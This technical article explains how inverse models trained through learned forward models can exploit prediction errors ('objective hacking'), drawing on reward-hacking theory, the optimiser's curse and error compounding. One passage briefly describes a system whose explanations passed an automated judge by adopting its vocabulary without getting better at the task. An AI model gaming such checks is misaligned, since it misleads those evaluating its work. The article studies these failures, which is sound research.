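# Objective hacking in learned inverse models, and whether broad random training data prevents it

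## How an inverse model is trained through a forward model

An inverse model is a neural network that takes a system's present state and a goal, and outputs actions meant to reach that goal. A forward model takes a starting state and a sequence of actions, and predicts the states or rewards that follow. Engineers can use the forward model to train the inverse model. The inverse model outputs actions, the forward model predicts their effect, a formula called the objective scores the prediction, and an optimiser adjusts the inverse model to improve the score. This requires neither running a real machine nor supplying correct actions. But the score is based on predictions, so if the forward model learned from a narrow set of recordings, the inverse model can arrive at actions that do well in prediction but fail in reality. Here, objective hacking means this failure, in which the score improves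 only because the optimiser exploits errors in the forward model. Kapitonova and Ball (2026) call it forward-model hacking in *Neuro-Inspired Inverse Learning for Planning and Control*, and found that broad, random recordings prevented it in one simulated game. It is an open question how widely this remedy works.

A robot arm with three joints, moving in a flat plane to reach a point on a table, illustrates the forward and inverse directions. In the forward direction, from cause to effect, the three joint angles determine exactly one hand position. The inverse direction starts from a point on the table and finds joint angles that put the hand there. Because the point has two coordinates and the arm has three angles, there are in general infinitely many solutions, and the robot needs one of them.

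The accuracy of a forward model of this arm is limited by the recorded movements used to fit it. The support of the data is the region of states and actions that those recordings contain. If the operator only moved the arm over the right half of the table, a reach to the left lies outside the support ("off-support"), and the forward model has to extrapolate. Coverage is the share of the states and actions the optimiser may try that the recordings represent. The same recordings can give good coverage for a job on the right half of the table and poor coverage for a job that spans all of it.

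### Learning the inverse directly, and why it fails

Direct inverse modelling, the obvious way to train an inverse model, doesn't use a forward model. The arm moves at random, and the network learns from the recorded movements, with each hand position as the input and the joint angles that produced it as the target. Hoffmann (2005) explains in *Feed-forward networks as internal models* that this method fails when different motor commands lead to the same result, because the network averages across them. It averages because networks are usually trained to minimise squared error, and the output that minimises this error for a given input is the mean of all the targets that go with it.

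Averaging two correct postures can produce a wrong one. For example, a two-joint arm with links of length 1 can reach a target straight ahead at a distance of about 1.41 with its elbow out to the left (shoulder at +45 degrees, elbow at −90) or to the right (shoulder at −45, elbow at +90). Averaging the joint angles gives 0 and 0, which straightens the arm and puts the hand at a distance of 2, well past the target.

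Averaging does no harm when the good actions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two good actions is also good. In *Learning with Distal Teachers*, Vijayakumar says a non-unique inverse can be learned only under this condition. A system whose outcome is the sum of two actions meets the condition, because the solutions for a given outcome lie on a straight line and so does their mean, but jointed arms do not meet it.

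Ghahramani (1994), in *Solving inverse problems using an EM approach to density estimation*, measured the problem with a simulated three-joint arm whose links were 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5 long. An ordinary network trained on 1,000 pairs of hand positions and joint angles had a root-mean-square error of 1.211 on 200 test targets, nearly half the arm's full length. A coarse search over network sizes and learning rates did not help. Ghahramani then fitted a probability density, a mixture of 60 bell-shaped components, to such pairs. Taking the mean of that density for each target gave an error of 1.128, hardly better than the network. Using only the estimate from the most probable component gave 0.134. The pairs therefore contained usable answers, but averaging lost them. Larger networks have not solved the problem. Stephan, Dontsov and colleagues (2023), in *On Learning of Inverse Kinematics for Highly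 Redundant Robots with Neural Networks*, still name the ambiguity of solutions as the key challenge for robots with many spare joints.

### The distal teacher

Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart found a way around this in the early 1990s. Supervised learning requires a teacher who can supply the right output. In control, the teacher usually knows only the right outcome, and an unknown dynamical system lies between the action and that outcome, as Jordan and Rumelhart (1991) explain in *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*. For example, someone can point to a spot on the table without knowing the joint angles an arm would need to reach it. They called this a distal (remote) teacher, and their 1992 journal paper made the method standard.

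The method first fits a forward model to observed movements, angles in and hand position out. This direction has one answer per input, so the averaging problem does not arise. It then chains the two networks. A target $t$ enters the inverse model, which outputs angles $u$. The forward model turns $u$ into a predicted hand position $\hat{y}$. The miss, $t-\hat{y}$, then travels backwards by backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how much each part of a network contributed to an error. It passes through the forward model, whose weights stay fixed, and reaches the inverse model, whose weights change. With $J=\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert t-\hat{y}\rVert^2$ as the objective and $w$ for the weights of the inverse model, the gradient is

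$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = -\left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial u}\right)^{\!\top}(t-\hat{y}).$$

The last factor in the product is the miss in table coordinates. The middle factor, the Jacobian of the forward model, is how much the predicted hand position changes when each joint angle changes slightly, so it converts a miss on the table into a correction at the joints. The first factor converts that correction into a change in the weights.

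This removes the averaging problem because the error is now measured at the hand. Bending the elbow left or right gives zero error, while keeping the arm straight gives a large error, so training doesn't push the network toward a compromise between the two bends. Which bend it learns may depend on its starting weights. A designer who prefers one solution can add a second term to the objective. Vijayakumar uses the squared size of the action, which favours the solution with the smallest action.

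Vijayakumar allows the inverse model to be trained on either the real error, which is the distance between the target and where the hand actually went, or the predicted error, which is the distance between the target and where the forward model puts the hand. The real error requires an arm movement for every update, while the predicted error requires only computation and so appeals to people who have many recordings but no robot available. However, when the inverse model is trained on the predicted error, nothing in its training checks the forward model against the arm.

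The same method works for consequences that lie in the future. In *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, Jordan and Jacobs trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the only feedback from the environment was a signal that the pole had fallen or the cart had run out of track. The forward model learned to predict the inverse of the time left until failure, and the controller learned to push that prediction towards zero. Eighteen of twenty runs ended with a balanced pole. Jordan and Jacobs also noticed that if the state already determines the action, a forward model can predict well and still give meaningless derivatives, because it can make those predictions without learning what the action itself contributes.

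### The recipe for whole action sequences

Kapitonova and Ball extend the distal teacher from one action to long sequences and call the resulting networks Inverters. Their simplest task is a benchmark maze in which a point mass must travel through a U-shaped corridor to a goal.

Training begins with the forward model, a small transformer with 847,000 weights. It learns to predict 16 steps of motion from a starting state and 16 actions. Its training data come from recordings of a simple feedback controller steering the point mass between random waypoints. Each recorded transition consists of a state, the action taken there, and the next state.

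The forward model's weights are then frozen. If they could still change, the optimiser could improve the score by making the forward model's predictions more favourable, without improving the actions.

The third step trains the inverse model. Each training example takes a starting state at random from the recordings and, as its goal, the state that the same recording reached 128 steps later, so the goal is one that the point mass can in fact reach in that time. The inverse model outputs all 128 actions in a single pass. The frozen forward model predicts the path in eight chunks of 16 steps, each chunk starting from the predicted end of the one before. The objective scores the whole predicted path, and backpropagation carries the derivative of that score back through all eight chunks to every one of the 128 actions, and from there to the weights of the inverse model. In condensed notation,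 the rule of Kapitonova and Ball is

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{J}(\hat{s},a,c)\big],\qquad\text{where}\quad a=g_\phi(s_0,c)\quad\text{and}\quad \hat{s}=f_\theta(s_0,a).$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state and $c$ is the goal (or, in a long maze, the next waypoint). The inverse model $g_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, outputs a sequence $a$ of $T$ actions. The forward model $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, predicts every state from step 1 to step $T$, and $\hat{s}$ is that prediction. The objective $\mathcal{J}$ maps the predicted states, the actions and the goal to one number, where lower is better. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over starting states and goals. The minimum is over $\phi$ alone because $\theta$ is frozen. With a single action and an objective that depends only on the final state, the rule reduces to Jordan and Rumelhart's.

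The objective can be almost anything, provided that one can differentiate it with respect to the actions: a distance to the goal at the end, a cost that accrues on the way, a penalty on violent movements, even the output of another learned network that predicts reward. For the U-shaped maze the main term is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\exp\!\big(-\lVert \hat{p}_t-p_g\rVert\big),$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$ and $p_g$ is the position of the goal. A step spent exactly on the goal contributes 1 to the sum, and a step spent three units away contributes about 0.05. Since every step counts, a path that arrives early and stays put beats one that arrives late. (A second term discourages predicted positions that the recordings never visited.) An action near the start of the sequence therefore gets credit for its effect on every later position, and Kapitonova and Ball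 attribute to this the smooth paths of their Inverters, which had the lowest peak curvature of the methods that they compared.

The forward model is not used after training. The inverse model runs once to produce a sequence of actions. The machine either executes the whole sequence without checking its state, or executes the first few actions and then runs the inverse model again from its current state. Generating new sequences more often improves success. In the two larger point-mass mazes, the mass reached its goal in every episode with a new sequence every 16 steps, but in only 84% and 86% of episodes when all 128 actions were executed each time.

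### What sets this apart from other ways of learning to act

The clearest difference lies in what the learner gets to learn from.

| Approach | Signal | When the optimising happens | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | The action an expert took | During training | A copy of the expert's action or sequence |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward, one number | During training | One action at a time |
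| Test-time planning | The score of predicted outcomes in the case at hand | At every use | A sequence for that case |
| Inverse model trained through a forward model | The derivative of the objective with respect to every action | During training | A whole sequence in one pass |

In imitation learning, someone supplies the joint angles for the arm. In reinforcement learning, someone says "warmer" or "colder" after the arm has moved, and the learner has to estimate from many such responses which joint was responsible. Training through a forward model gives a separate correction for each joint at each moment. Kapitonova and Ball call this gradient exact, in contrast to the estimates of reinforcement learning. It is the exact derivative of what the forward model predicts, but whether it points the right way for the real arm depends on how accurate the forward model is at that point.

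Test-time planning is the most similar method. It also searches for actions that score well under a forward model, but it repeats the search for each case, whereas an inverse model searches once, during training, and stores the result in its weights. Both are learned planners, meaning systems that choose actions by optimising against a forward model. The distinction from reinforcement learning is less clear than the table suggests, because some reinforcement learners, such as Dreamer, also pass gradients through a learned model of the world. Unlike Dreamer, the Inverter produces the full sequence in one pass.

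This approach is attractive because it is fast and scores well. On nine maze tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for learning control, Kapitonova and Ball report scores on average 24.2% above the strongest earlier method for each task (from 1.9% below to 78.2% above), with a tenth to a hundredth of the computing time of most competing methods. More than half of that average gain comes from two large mazes with a simulated walking "ant". Tuning also used about 900 trial episodes per task in the simulator, so the scores do not come from recorded data alone.

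In the U-shaped maze, the recorded controller mostly applied moderate forces, while the Inverter applied forces at or near the limit for much of the way. This is close to what optimal-control theory prescribes for the fastest path of an idealised point mass. The gain came from finding better actions than those in the data, which was possible only because the forward model's predictions still held outside the data's support. They held for a point mass with simple physics. In the simulated game, they failed when the forward model had learned from recordings of competent play.

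## What counts as objective hacking

Every learned forward model makes errors, but many of these errors do not harm the inverse model. Suppose a forward model of the point mass in the maze predicts that every route to the goal takes ten steps longer than it really does. The route it predicts to be fastest is still the fastest in reality, so training leads to the right actions. Now suppose a second forward model is accurate everywhere except at one corner, where it predicts that the mass can pass through the wall. It is more accurate on average than the first, but the shortcut through the wall gets the best predicted score, so the inverse model learns to drive the mass into the wall.

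Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, draws the same line for scores in general. A score that equals the true reward plus a constant is miscalibrated, but it puts all outputs in the right order, so picking the highest-scoring outputs cannot systematically lower the true reward. Overestimating by a constant factor is just as harmless. A forward model that predicted eight times the real reward for every plan would still put the best plan first.

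### A reversal of rank

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the harmful kind of error by ranking alone. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an inverse model is one example. Let $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ be the total reward that the policy $\pi$ earns on average in the real environment, and $J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$ the total that it earns in the forward model's predictions. The forward model is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

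$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi')\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi).$$

So the forward model ranks $\pi'$ above $\pi$, although $\pi$ is actually better. Both comparisons use the same reward function, so the disagreement comes entirely from the predicted effects of actions. Average prediction error, the usual measure of a forward model, does not test for this kind of disagreement.

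The definition includes trivial cases. Suppose the robot arm's forward model places the hand two centimetres to the left of its true position. The model then predicts that a posture that touches the target will miss it by two centimetres, and that a posture that misses by two centimetres to the right will touch it. This reversal meets the definition, though few people would call a two-centimetre miss hacking.

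A reversed pair also makes hacking possible but not certain, because training may never reach it. The 2026 definition adapts one for reward functions from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). That paper cautions that the absence of reversed pairs guarantees no hacking will occur, but their presence is far from guaranteeing that it will. Some reversals involve behaviour that is excellent in reality but scores badly, and these matter little because an optimiser that climbs the score is unlikely to find such behaviour. The paper's example is an agent that learns to wash dishes and is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

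Establishing hacking therefore requires looking at the path the optimiser took. Wahi identifies over-optimisation by a rise in the score between two training steps while an independent measure of performance falls. Performance can also stay flat. In a case Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of a system's explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The explanations had picked up the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Objective hacking covers both cases. It occurs when the predicted score rises because of the forward model's errors and the real outcome does not rise with it.

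Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the condition for avoiding all reversals "clearly too restrictive" and instead define hacking relative to a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving that the designer has in mind. A score is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. This requirement excludes scores that were never any good, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars drive normally. Once a reinforcement learner optimises average speed, the correlation breaks down and commutes get longer than under the base policy.

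For an inverse model, the natural base policy is the controller that produced the recordings. If the model outperforms that controller but performed even better a thousand training steps earlier, it has hacked its objective by the reversal standard but not by the baseline standard. The baseline standard is easier to apply because it requires only two measurements of real performance. The reversal standard detects a decline before the whole gain is lost, and it is the definition used in the theorems on whether a forward model can avoid exploitation.

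Other papers use the term "objective hacking" differently. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to image generators that over-optimise an imperfect measure of visual quality. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses "objective-level hacking" for spurious training signals that arise when a language model's training gives individual tokens the wrong weight.

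### Why some reversal is nearly always there

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves as its main theorem that a reversed pair exists under very mild conditions. The set of policies must contain an open subset, meaning it includes some policy together with all sufficiently small variations of its action probabilities. The policies must not all have the same value, either in reality or under the forward model, since there would then be nothing to rank. The forward model's ranking of the policies must also differ from the real one. Whenever these conditions hold, the forward model is exploitable, even if its ranking is very good.

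The proof considers small changes to a policy, which slightly change both its predicted value and its real value. If such a change raises the predicted value and lowers the real one, the policies before and after it are a reversed pair. Avoiding reversed pairs would require every small change that raises the predicted value to raise the real value too. In a finite environment, a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so if the predicted and real values agree in this way within one small region, they must rank all policies the same way.

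The theorem still holds if we consider only the policies that come within any fixed margin of the best one, or only those that choose a single action nearly all the time.

The theorem does not quite cover inverse models. Its proof assumes finitely many states and actions and policies that randomise, whereas positions and forces in the maze are continuous and an inverse model outputs one definite sequence. But the local step of the argument still applies. At any setting of the inverse model's weights, one direction of change improves the predicted score fastest, and one improves the real outcome fastest. Unless these directions coincide, some small change to the weights raises the score and makes the outcome worse, at least where the outcome varies smoothly with the weights. The two directions are unlikely to coincide exactly in a network with 1.5 million weights, such as the Inverter for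 the maze.

The same picture explains why training can succeed even if reversals exist everywhere. The optimiser moves roughly in the direction that improves the predicted score fastest, rather than trying adjustments at random. A small step in that direction harms the real outcome only where it is more than 90 degrees from the direction that improves the real outcome fastest. A forward model can be well short of perfect and still keep the optimiser within 90 degrees.

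### How far ahead it is safe to plan

The theorem leaves open how large the reversal is, and a tiny one is no cause for concern. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A forward model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable only if one policy is better than the other by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality but worse by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model's predictions.

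With this relaxed definition there is a guarantee, and it depends on how far ahead the planner looks. Total reward here means discounted reward: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to looking about 10 steps ahead. The error of the forward model, $\delta$, is the total variation distance between the predicted and the real distribution of the next state, which is the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The theorem uses the value of $\delta$ at whichever state and action the forward model predicts worst. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

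$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

When the tolerance is 1, the most a policy can earn in one step, the term $(1-\varepsilon)^2$ is zero and the formula becomes $H = 1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. An error of 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of $1 + 10 = 11$ steps. Making the forward model a hundred times more accurate, with an error of 0.0001, allows $1 + 100 = 101$ steps, so the safe horizon is about nine times as long.

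The proof includes a small example that reaches this limit exactly. A machine gives a reward of 1 per step while it runs and 0 after it breaks. It has two operating modes, A and B. In reality, A is safe and B breaks the machine with probability $\delta$ at each step. The forward model predicts the reverse, so a planner that relies on it chooses B.

| Model error $\delta$ | Effective horizon | Real value of A | Real value of B | Loss from choosing B |
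|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 101 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 101 | 100 | 1 |

In the middle row, the forward model is wrong about one step in a hundred. This halves the total reward, because the small chance of a breakdown recurs throughout a long horizon.

The formula implies that better training data lengthens the safe horizon $H$ but does not eliminate exploitation, because $H$ is finite whenever the error is above zero. The kind of data also matters more than the amount, because $\delta$ is the error at the worst state and action. If the worst prediction concerns an action that the controller never takes, a million more recordings of that controller may bring the average error close to zero and leave $\delta$ unchanged. Only recordings of that action can lower $\delta$. This is the best theoretical reason to expect broad data to help, but it also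 means that a real guarantee would be hard to achieve, because neglecting a single action is enough to invalidate it.

However, the formula is very pessimistic as a forecast for a particular forward model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares it with actual reversals in a three-state environment at an effective horizon of 10, using policies that choose between two actions with the same probabilities in every state. A forward model with an error of 0.81 produced a largest reversal of 0.66, where the bound allowed 8.79. Another had a smaller error, 0.64, but a much larger reversal, 4.35. A third had an error of 0.14 and produced no reversals. The size of the error is a poor predictor of the size of the reversal, which depends on which policies the errors favour.

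The formula gives no useful number for the mazes, because Kapitonova and Ball's forward model for the maze predicts a single next state instead of a distribution. The total variation distance between two single states is 1 unless they are identical, so even a millimetre's error counts as the largest possible. At a tolerance of 1, the formula would permit an effective horizon of 2 steps, but their Inverter plans 128 steps and reaches the goal. Short-horizon planning is sufficient for safety under the theorem, but a long horizon can evidently work too when the dynamics are simple.

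### Wrong dynamics and wrong rewards

An objective combines a prediction of what will happen with a rule for scoring it, and either can be wrong. In the cases so far, the scoring rule was right and the predicted dynamics were wrong. Skalse and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the predicted dynamics are correct but the reward function is a flawed stand-in for the true one.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a cleaning robot. The owner wants the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen clean and cares about all three equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, which reverses the owner's preference for two clean rooms over one. If the robot earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, the reward function still ignores the kitchen, but no plan that scores higher is worse for the owner.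 So a reward function can leave something out and still be safe to optimise, at least when the robot chooses among a few fixed plans. But Skalse and colleagues proved that if the robot may also choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, every non-constant reward function that ranks plans differently from the true one reverses the order of some pair of plans. This result is a special case of the 2026 theorem about forward models.

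*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that wrong dynamics can always be recast as a wrong reward. When a forward model ranks two policies in the wrong order, the new reward for each state-action pair is how often the worse policy visits it under the real dynamics, minus how often the better policy does. The worse policy earns more of this reward under the real dynamics, so the reward ranks the two policies wrongly, just as the forward model did. However, the new reward reproduces only this one reversal and need not match the forward model's ranking of any other policies.

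The reverse translation, from a flawed reward to an error about dynamics, can fail. Suppose a panel has two buttons, and the true reward gives points for pressing the left one while a flawed reward gives points for pressing the right one. One policy always presses left and another always presses right. Neither the rewards nor the policies depend on the panel's state, so where a button press leads doesn't affect the total reward. Every forward model, however bad, therefore predicts the correct total for both policies. The flawed reward reverses the ranking of the two policies, which no error about dynamics could do.

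Reward errors and dynamics errors also differ when there are only finitely many policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues proved that an imperfect but safe reward function then always exists, under a minor condition that the 2026 paper adds. There is no such guarantee for dynamics. The counterexample is rather benign, though, because it is a task with three policies that every forward model ranks correctly, so no imperfect ranking is possible.

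The distinction determines which repair can work. More recordings of an arm in motion can correct a forward model that misjudges where the arm will go, but not a target that an engineer specified wrongly. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly distinguish learning from recorded data, where the limit is a lack of coverage, from their own setting, where the reward function is misspecified. Some systems mix the two problems. In Kapitonova and Ball's game, a simulated ant collects pellets in a maze, and the forward model predicts directly whether each step of a plan will earn one, so it acts as both a learned reward function and a model of the dynamics. As a learned reward function, it resembles the reward models that language-model developers can over-optimise.

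### Full throttle in the maze

The U-shaped maze is a hard case for any definition that equates hacking with leaving the data. Kapitonova and Ball plotted the forces each method applied as points in a square of all allowed combinations. The Inverter's points gather at the edges and corners, where at least one of the two motors is at its limit. The recordings contain mostly moderate forces, so much of what the Inverter does is off-support. An engineer who saw only that plot might well suspect that the inverse model had found a fault in the forward model.

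Optimal-control theory gives a reason to think otherwise. For a point mass that moves along a line against drag, the equations of motion are

$$\dot{x}=v,\qquad \dot{v}=-\beta v+u,\qquad |u|\le u_{\max},$$

where $x$ is the position relative to the target, $v$ the velocity, $\beta$ the drag and $u$ the force. The fastest way to reach the target and stop there is to apply the full force towards it and then, after at most one switch, the full force against the motion. Moderate force is never optimal. The maze is not a straight line, and the benchmark requires only that the mass enter a region around the goal, not that it stop there, so Kapitonova and Ball offer this as a model of a single straight segment. It shows that actions at the limit are the right kind of action, without showing how close the Inverter came to the best possible path through the maze.

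In the real results, the Inverter had the highest average speed towards the goal of the methods compared and scored 161.6. SAC-N, a reinforcement learner and the strongest baseline in Kapitonova and Ball's main comparison, scored 130.6. They also list DecisionLLM, a planner built on a large language model, at 145.2. Large forces alone do not explain the gain, because conservative Q-learning, another reinforcement learner, also pushed its actions to the limit but switched direction at the wrong times and scored −8.9.

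By the reversal definition, this is not hacking. Training through the forward model favoured full throttle over the moderate forces in the recordings, and full throttle was better in reality too. The forward model surely had errors. When the Inverter made a new plan after 64 steps instead of executing all 128, its score rose to 165.2, as expected if the predicted path drifts a little from the real one. But that is ordinary prediction error, and it lowered the score by about 2%.

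The maze is a mild test in one respect. The actions left the support, but the positions mostly stayed within it because the objective penalized unvisited positions. The forward model therefore had to extrapolate from moderate forces to strong ones in familiar places, which is about as easy as extrapolation gets when acceleration is proportional to force. The result shows that an inverse model can do better by going off-support, but not that this is usually safe.

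Kapitonova and Ball describe hacking as "the same mechanism turning counter-productive". In both real gains and hacking, the gradient leads the inverse model away from the recorded actions and towards whatever is predicted to score better. Whether the real outcome improves depends on how accurate the forward model is in the new region. A rule that kept the inverse model close to the recorded actions would have prevented hacking in this maze, but it would also have prevented the gain. An alarm that measures distance from the data can't distinguish a gain from a hack, since it would have gone off here too. Finding out whether an off-support plan is a discovery or a hack requires executing it or having data from the region it enters.

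## Why optimisation finds the gaps left by narrow data

A forward model has to extrapolate when it predicts the result of an action that is missing from its training data. Some of these predictions are too pessimistic and others too optimistic. The optimiser looks for the highest predicted score, so it passes over actions with pessimistic predictions and ends up at ones with optimistic predictions. In a plan of many steps the errors also compound, because each prediction starts from the previous one. All of this can happen even when the model predicts its training data perfectly.

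### A robot that falls at high torque

In a constructed example, a robot's only action is to apply a torque between −2 and 2. The payoff equals the torque up to 1, but above 1 the robot falls and the payoff is 0. The best torque is therefore 1.

A careful operator records the robot at torques between 0 and 0.8 and never lets it fall. The straight line "payoff equals torque" fits these recordings without error, and it would also pass a test on new recordings by the same operator. The optimiser, however, can choose any torque in the full range. It picks a torque of 2, where the line predicts a payoff of 2, and the robot falls.

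A more flexible model would not solve this. The recordings are equally compatible with a payoff that keeps rising above 0.8, levels off or drops to zero, so the prediction at 2 depends on the form of the model and not on the robot. Wrongly predicting a rise is also worse than wrongly predicting a fall. A model that wrongly predicts a fall just above 0.8 keeps the robot at 0.8 and loses 0.2 of the possible payoff, while a model that wrongly predicts a rise loses all of it.

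Now suppose the operator draws torques uniformly from the whole range, so that a quarter of the recordings end in a fall. A flexible model can learn both the rise and the drop, and the optimiser picks a torque just under 1. (The margin is thin. If the model places the drop even slightly above 1, the optimiser will go there and the robot will fall.) A straight line fitted to the same recordings by least squares is

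$$\text{predicted payoff} = 0.5625 \times \text{torque} - 0.375.$$

It still slopes upwards, because three quarters of the recordings lie on the rising part. So the optimiser picks 2 again.

| Training data | Model | Torque chosen | Predicted payoff | Real payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, 0 to 0.8 | Straight line | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Uniform, −2 to 2 | Flexible | Just under 1 | Just under 1 | Just under 1 |
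| Uniform, −2 to 2 | Straight line | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |

Broad data cut the straight-line model's overestimate from 2 to 0.75 but did not change the decision, so broad coverage is not enough if the model is too simple to fit the data.

### The best-looking plan is usually overrated

The torque example has one large error in a known place, but selection also produces overestimates when the errors are small, random and unbiased. Suppose 1,000 plans are all really worth 0, and the forward model's prediction for each is off by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predictions are right on average, but the highest is about 3.2 too high. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula behind this figure, which approximates the expected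 maximum of $n$ such errors as $(0.2069\ln\ln n+0.942)^4$. For 10 plans the formula gives 1.5, and for a million it gives 4.9. The overestimate therefore grows with the number of plans searched, though ever more slowly.

The effect does not depend on the bell curve. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. If $R_i$ is the real value of plan $i$ and $\hat R_i$ an unbiased prediction of it, then

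$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat R_i\big]\;\ge\;\max_i \mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_i\big]=\max_i R_i .$$

No plan has a true value above the right-hand side, so on average the chosen plan's true value is no higher than its predicted value. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

The overestimate shrinks when the plans differ more in real value, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*. If the real values of the 1,000 plans also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking plan is overrated by about 2.3. With a standard deviation of 3, it is overrated by about 1.0, because a high prediction is then more likely to reflect a good plan than a lucky error.

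An overrated plan is not necessarily a bad choice. When all 1,000 plans are worth 0, the chosen plan may be overrated, but no other plan would have been better. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing the best treatment in an experiment, therefore separates the bias in the winner's estimated value from regret, the loss from not picking the best option. Objective hacking involves both, and regret arises most easily when the errors are larger for some plans than for others.

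Narrow data produce this pattern. Suppose 900 plans resemble the recordings, each with a true value of 1 and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Another 100 plans are off-support, each with a true value of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted value is about 1.3 among the familiar plans and about 2.5 among the off-support ones. The optimiser therefore almost always picks an off-support plan worth 0, even though the errors average zero in both groups and 90% of the plans are worth 1.

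If new recordings reduced the off-support errors to a standard deviation of 0.3, the best-looking off-support plan would have a predicted value of only about 0.75, and the optimiser would choose the good plans instead. The forward model's off-support errors need only be small compared with the real differences between plans.

### Following the gradient of the error

An optimiser that uses gradients does not have to come across a favourable error by chance. The predicted score is the real score plus an error $e$, so its gradient with respect to the actions $a$ is

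$$\nabla_a \hat R=\nabla_a R+\nabla_a e .$$

The optimiser follows the slope of real performance and the slope of the model's error at the same time. Near a plan that performs better than all similar plans, the slope of real performance is close to zero, so most of the remaining slope comes from the error. This is one reason why real performance can improve early in training and then decline.

A rough calculation shows how much more error gradient ascent can find than random sampling. The inverse model for the U-shaped maze outputs 128 actions of two forces each, or 256 numbers. If each number ranges from −1 to 1 and the error is a weighted sum of them with random weights, the largest error among 1,000 random plans is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Gradient ascent on the error alone would push every number to whichever limit increases the error, giving a total about 22 standard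 deviations above the average. Real errors are not linear, and increasing them usually lowers the real score, so 22 is an extreme case. But the gradient's advantage grows with the square root of the number of actions, and inverse models are meant to produce long action sequences.

### Errors build up along the plan

A forward model predicts a long plan in stages, so errors carry over from one stage to the next. Suppose every stage adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ and the dynamics multiply an existing error by $L$. After $T$ stages the total error is at most

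$$\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{T-1}).$$

| Effect of the dynamics on an existing error | After 16 stages | After 128 stages |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% per stage ($L=0.9$) | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Stays the same ($L=1$) | 0.16 | 1.28 |
| Grows by 10% per stage ($L=1.1$) | 0.36 | About 20,000 |

The table uses $\epsilon=0.01$. Small errors stay small in a strongly damped system, however long the plan is, but in an unstable system they grow and soon make long predictions useless. The point mass in the maze is closer to the damped case, because drag damps errors in its velocity. Kapitonova and Ball's forward model also predicts the 128 steps in eight chunks, so error passes from one chunk to the next only seven times.

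These are worst cases, and errors that point in random directions partly cancel. With $L=1$, random errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.11 after 128 stages instead of 1.28. Optimisation works against this cancellation, because a plan scores best when all its errors point in directions that raise its score. Errors early in the plan can raise the score especially far. If the forward model lets the point mass pass through the corner of a wall, one wrong step puts all the later predicted positions on the far side, where each one raises the score. Those positions may also be off-support, where further errors are likely. The safe horizon in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* results from the same accumulation of errors.

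The gradient can deteriorate along with the prediction. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) compared gradients for a simulated pendulum under the true dynamics and under a learned forward model. As the plan got longer, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio stayed stable under the true dynamics but fell under the learned model. The drop was severe beyond ten steps for an earlier planner that starts from random actions.

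### Why a competent demonstrator makes this worse

A good controller takes nearly the same action every time it is in the same state, so its recordings show what that action does but not what other actions would have done.

For example, a controller keeps a cart at a mark on a track. When the cart is at distance $x$ from the mark, the controller always applies the push $u=-x$. The cart's real motion is $x'=x+0.5u$, where $x'$ is the next distance, so the distance halves at each step in every recording. Three forward models fit these recordings perfectly.

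| Forward model | Predicted effect of a push | Push chosen to reach the mark from $x=1$ | Where the cart really ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x'=x+0.5u$ | Correct | −2 | 0 |
| $x'=0.5x$ | None | No preference | Depends on the push |
| $x'=-0.5u$ | Opposite to the real effect | 0 | 1 |
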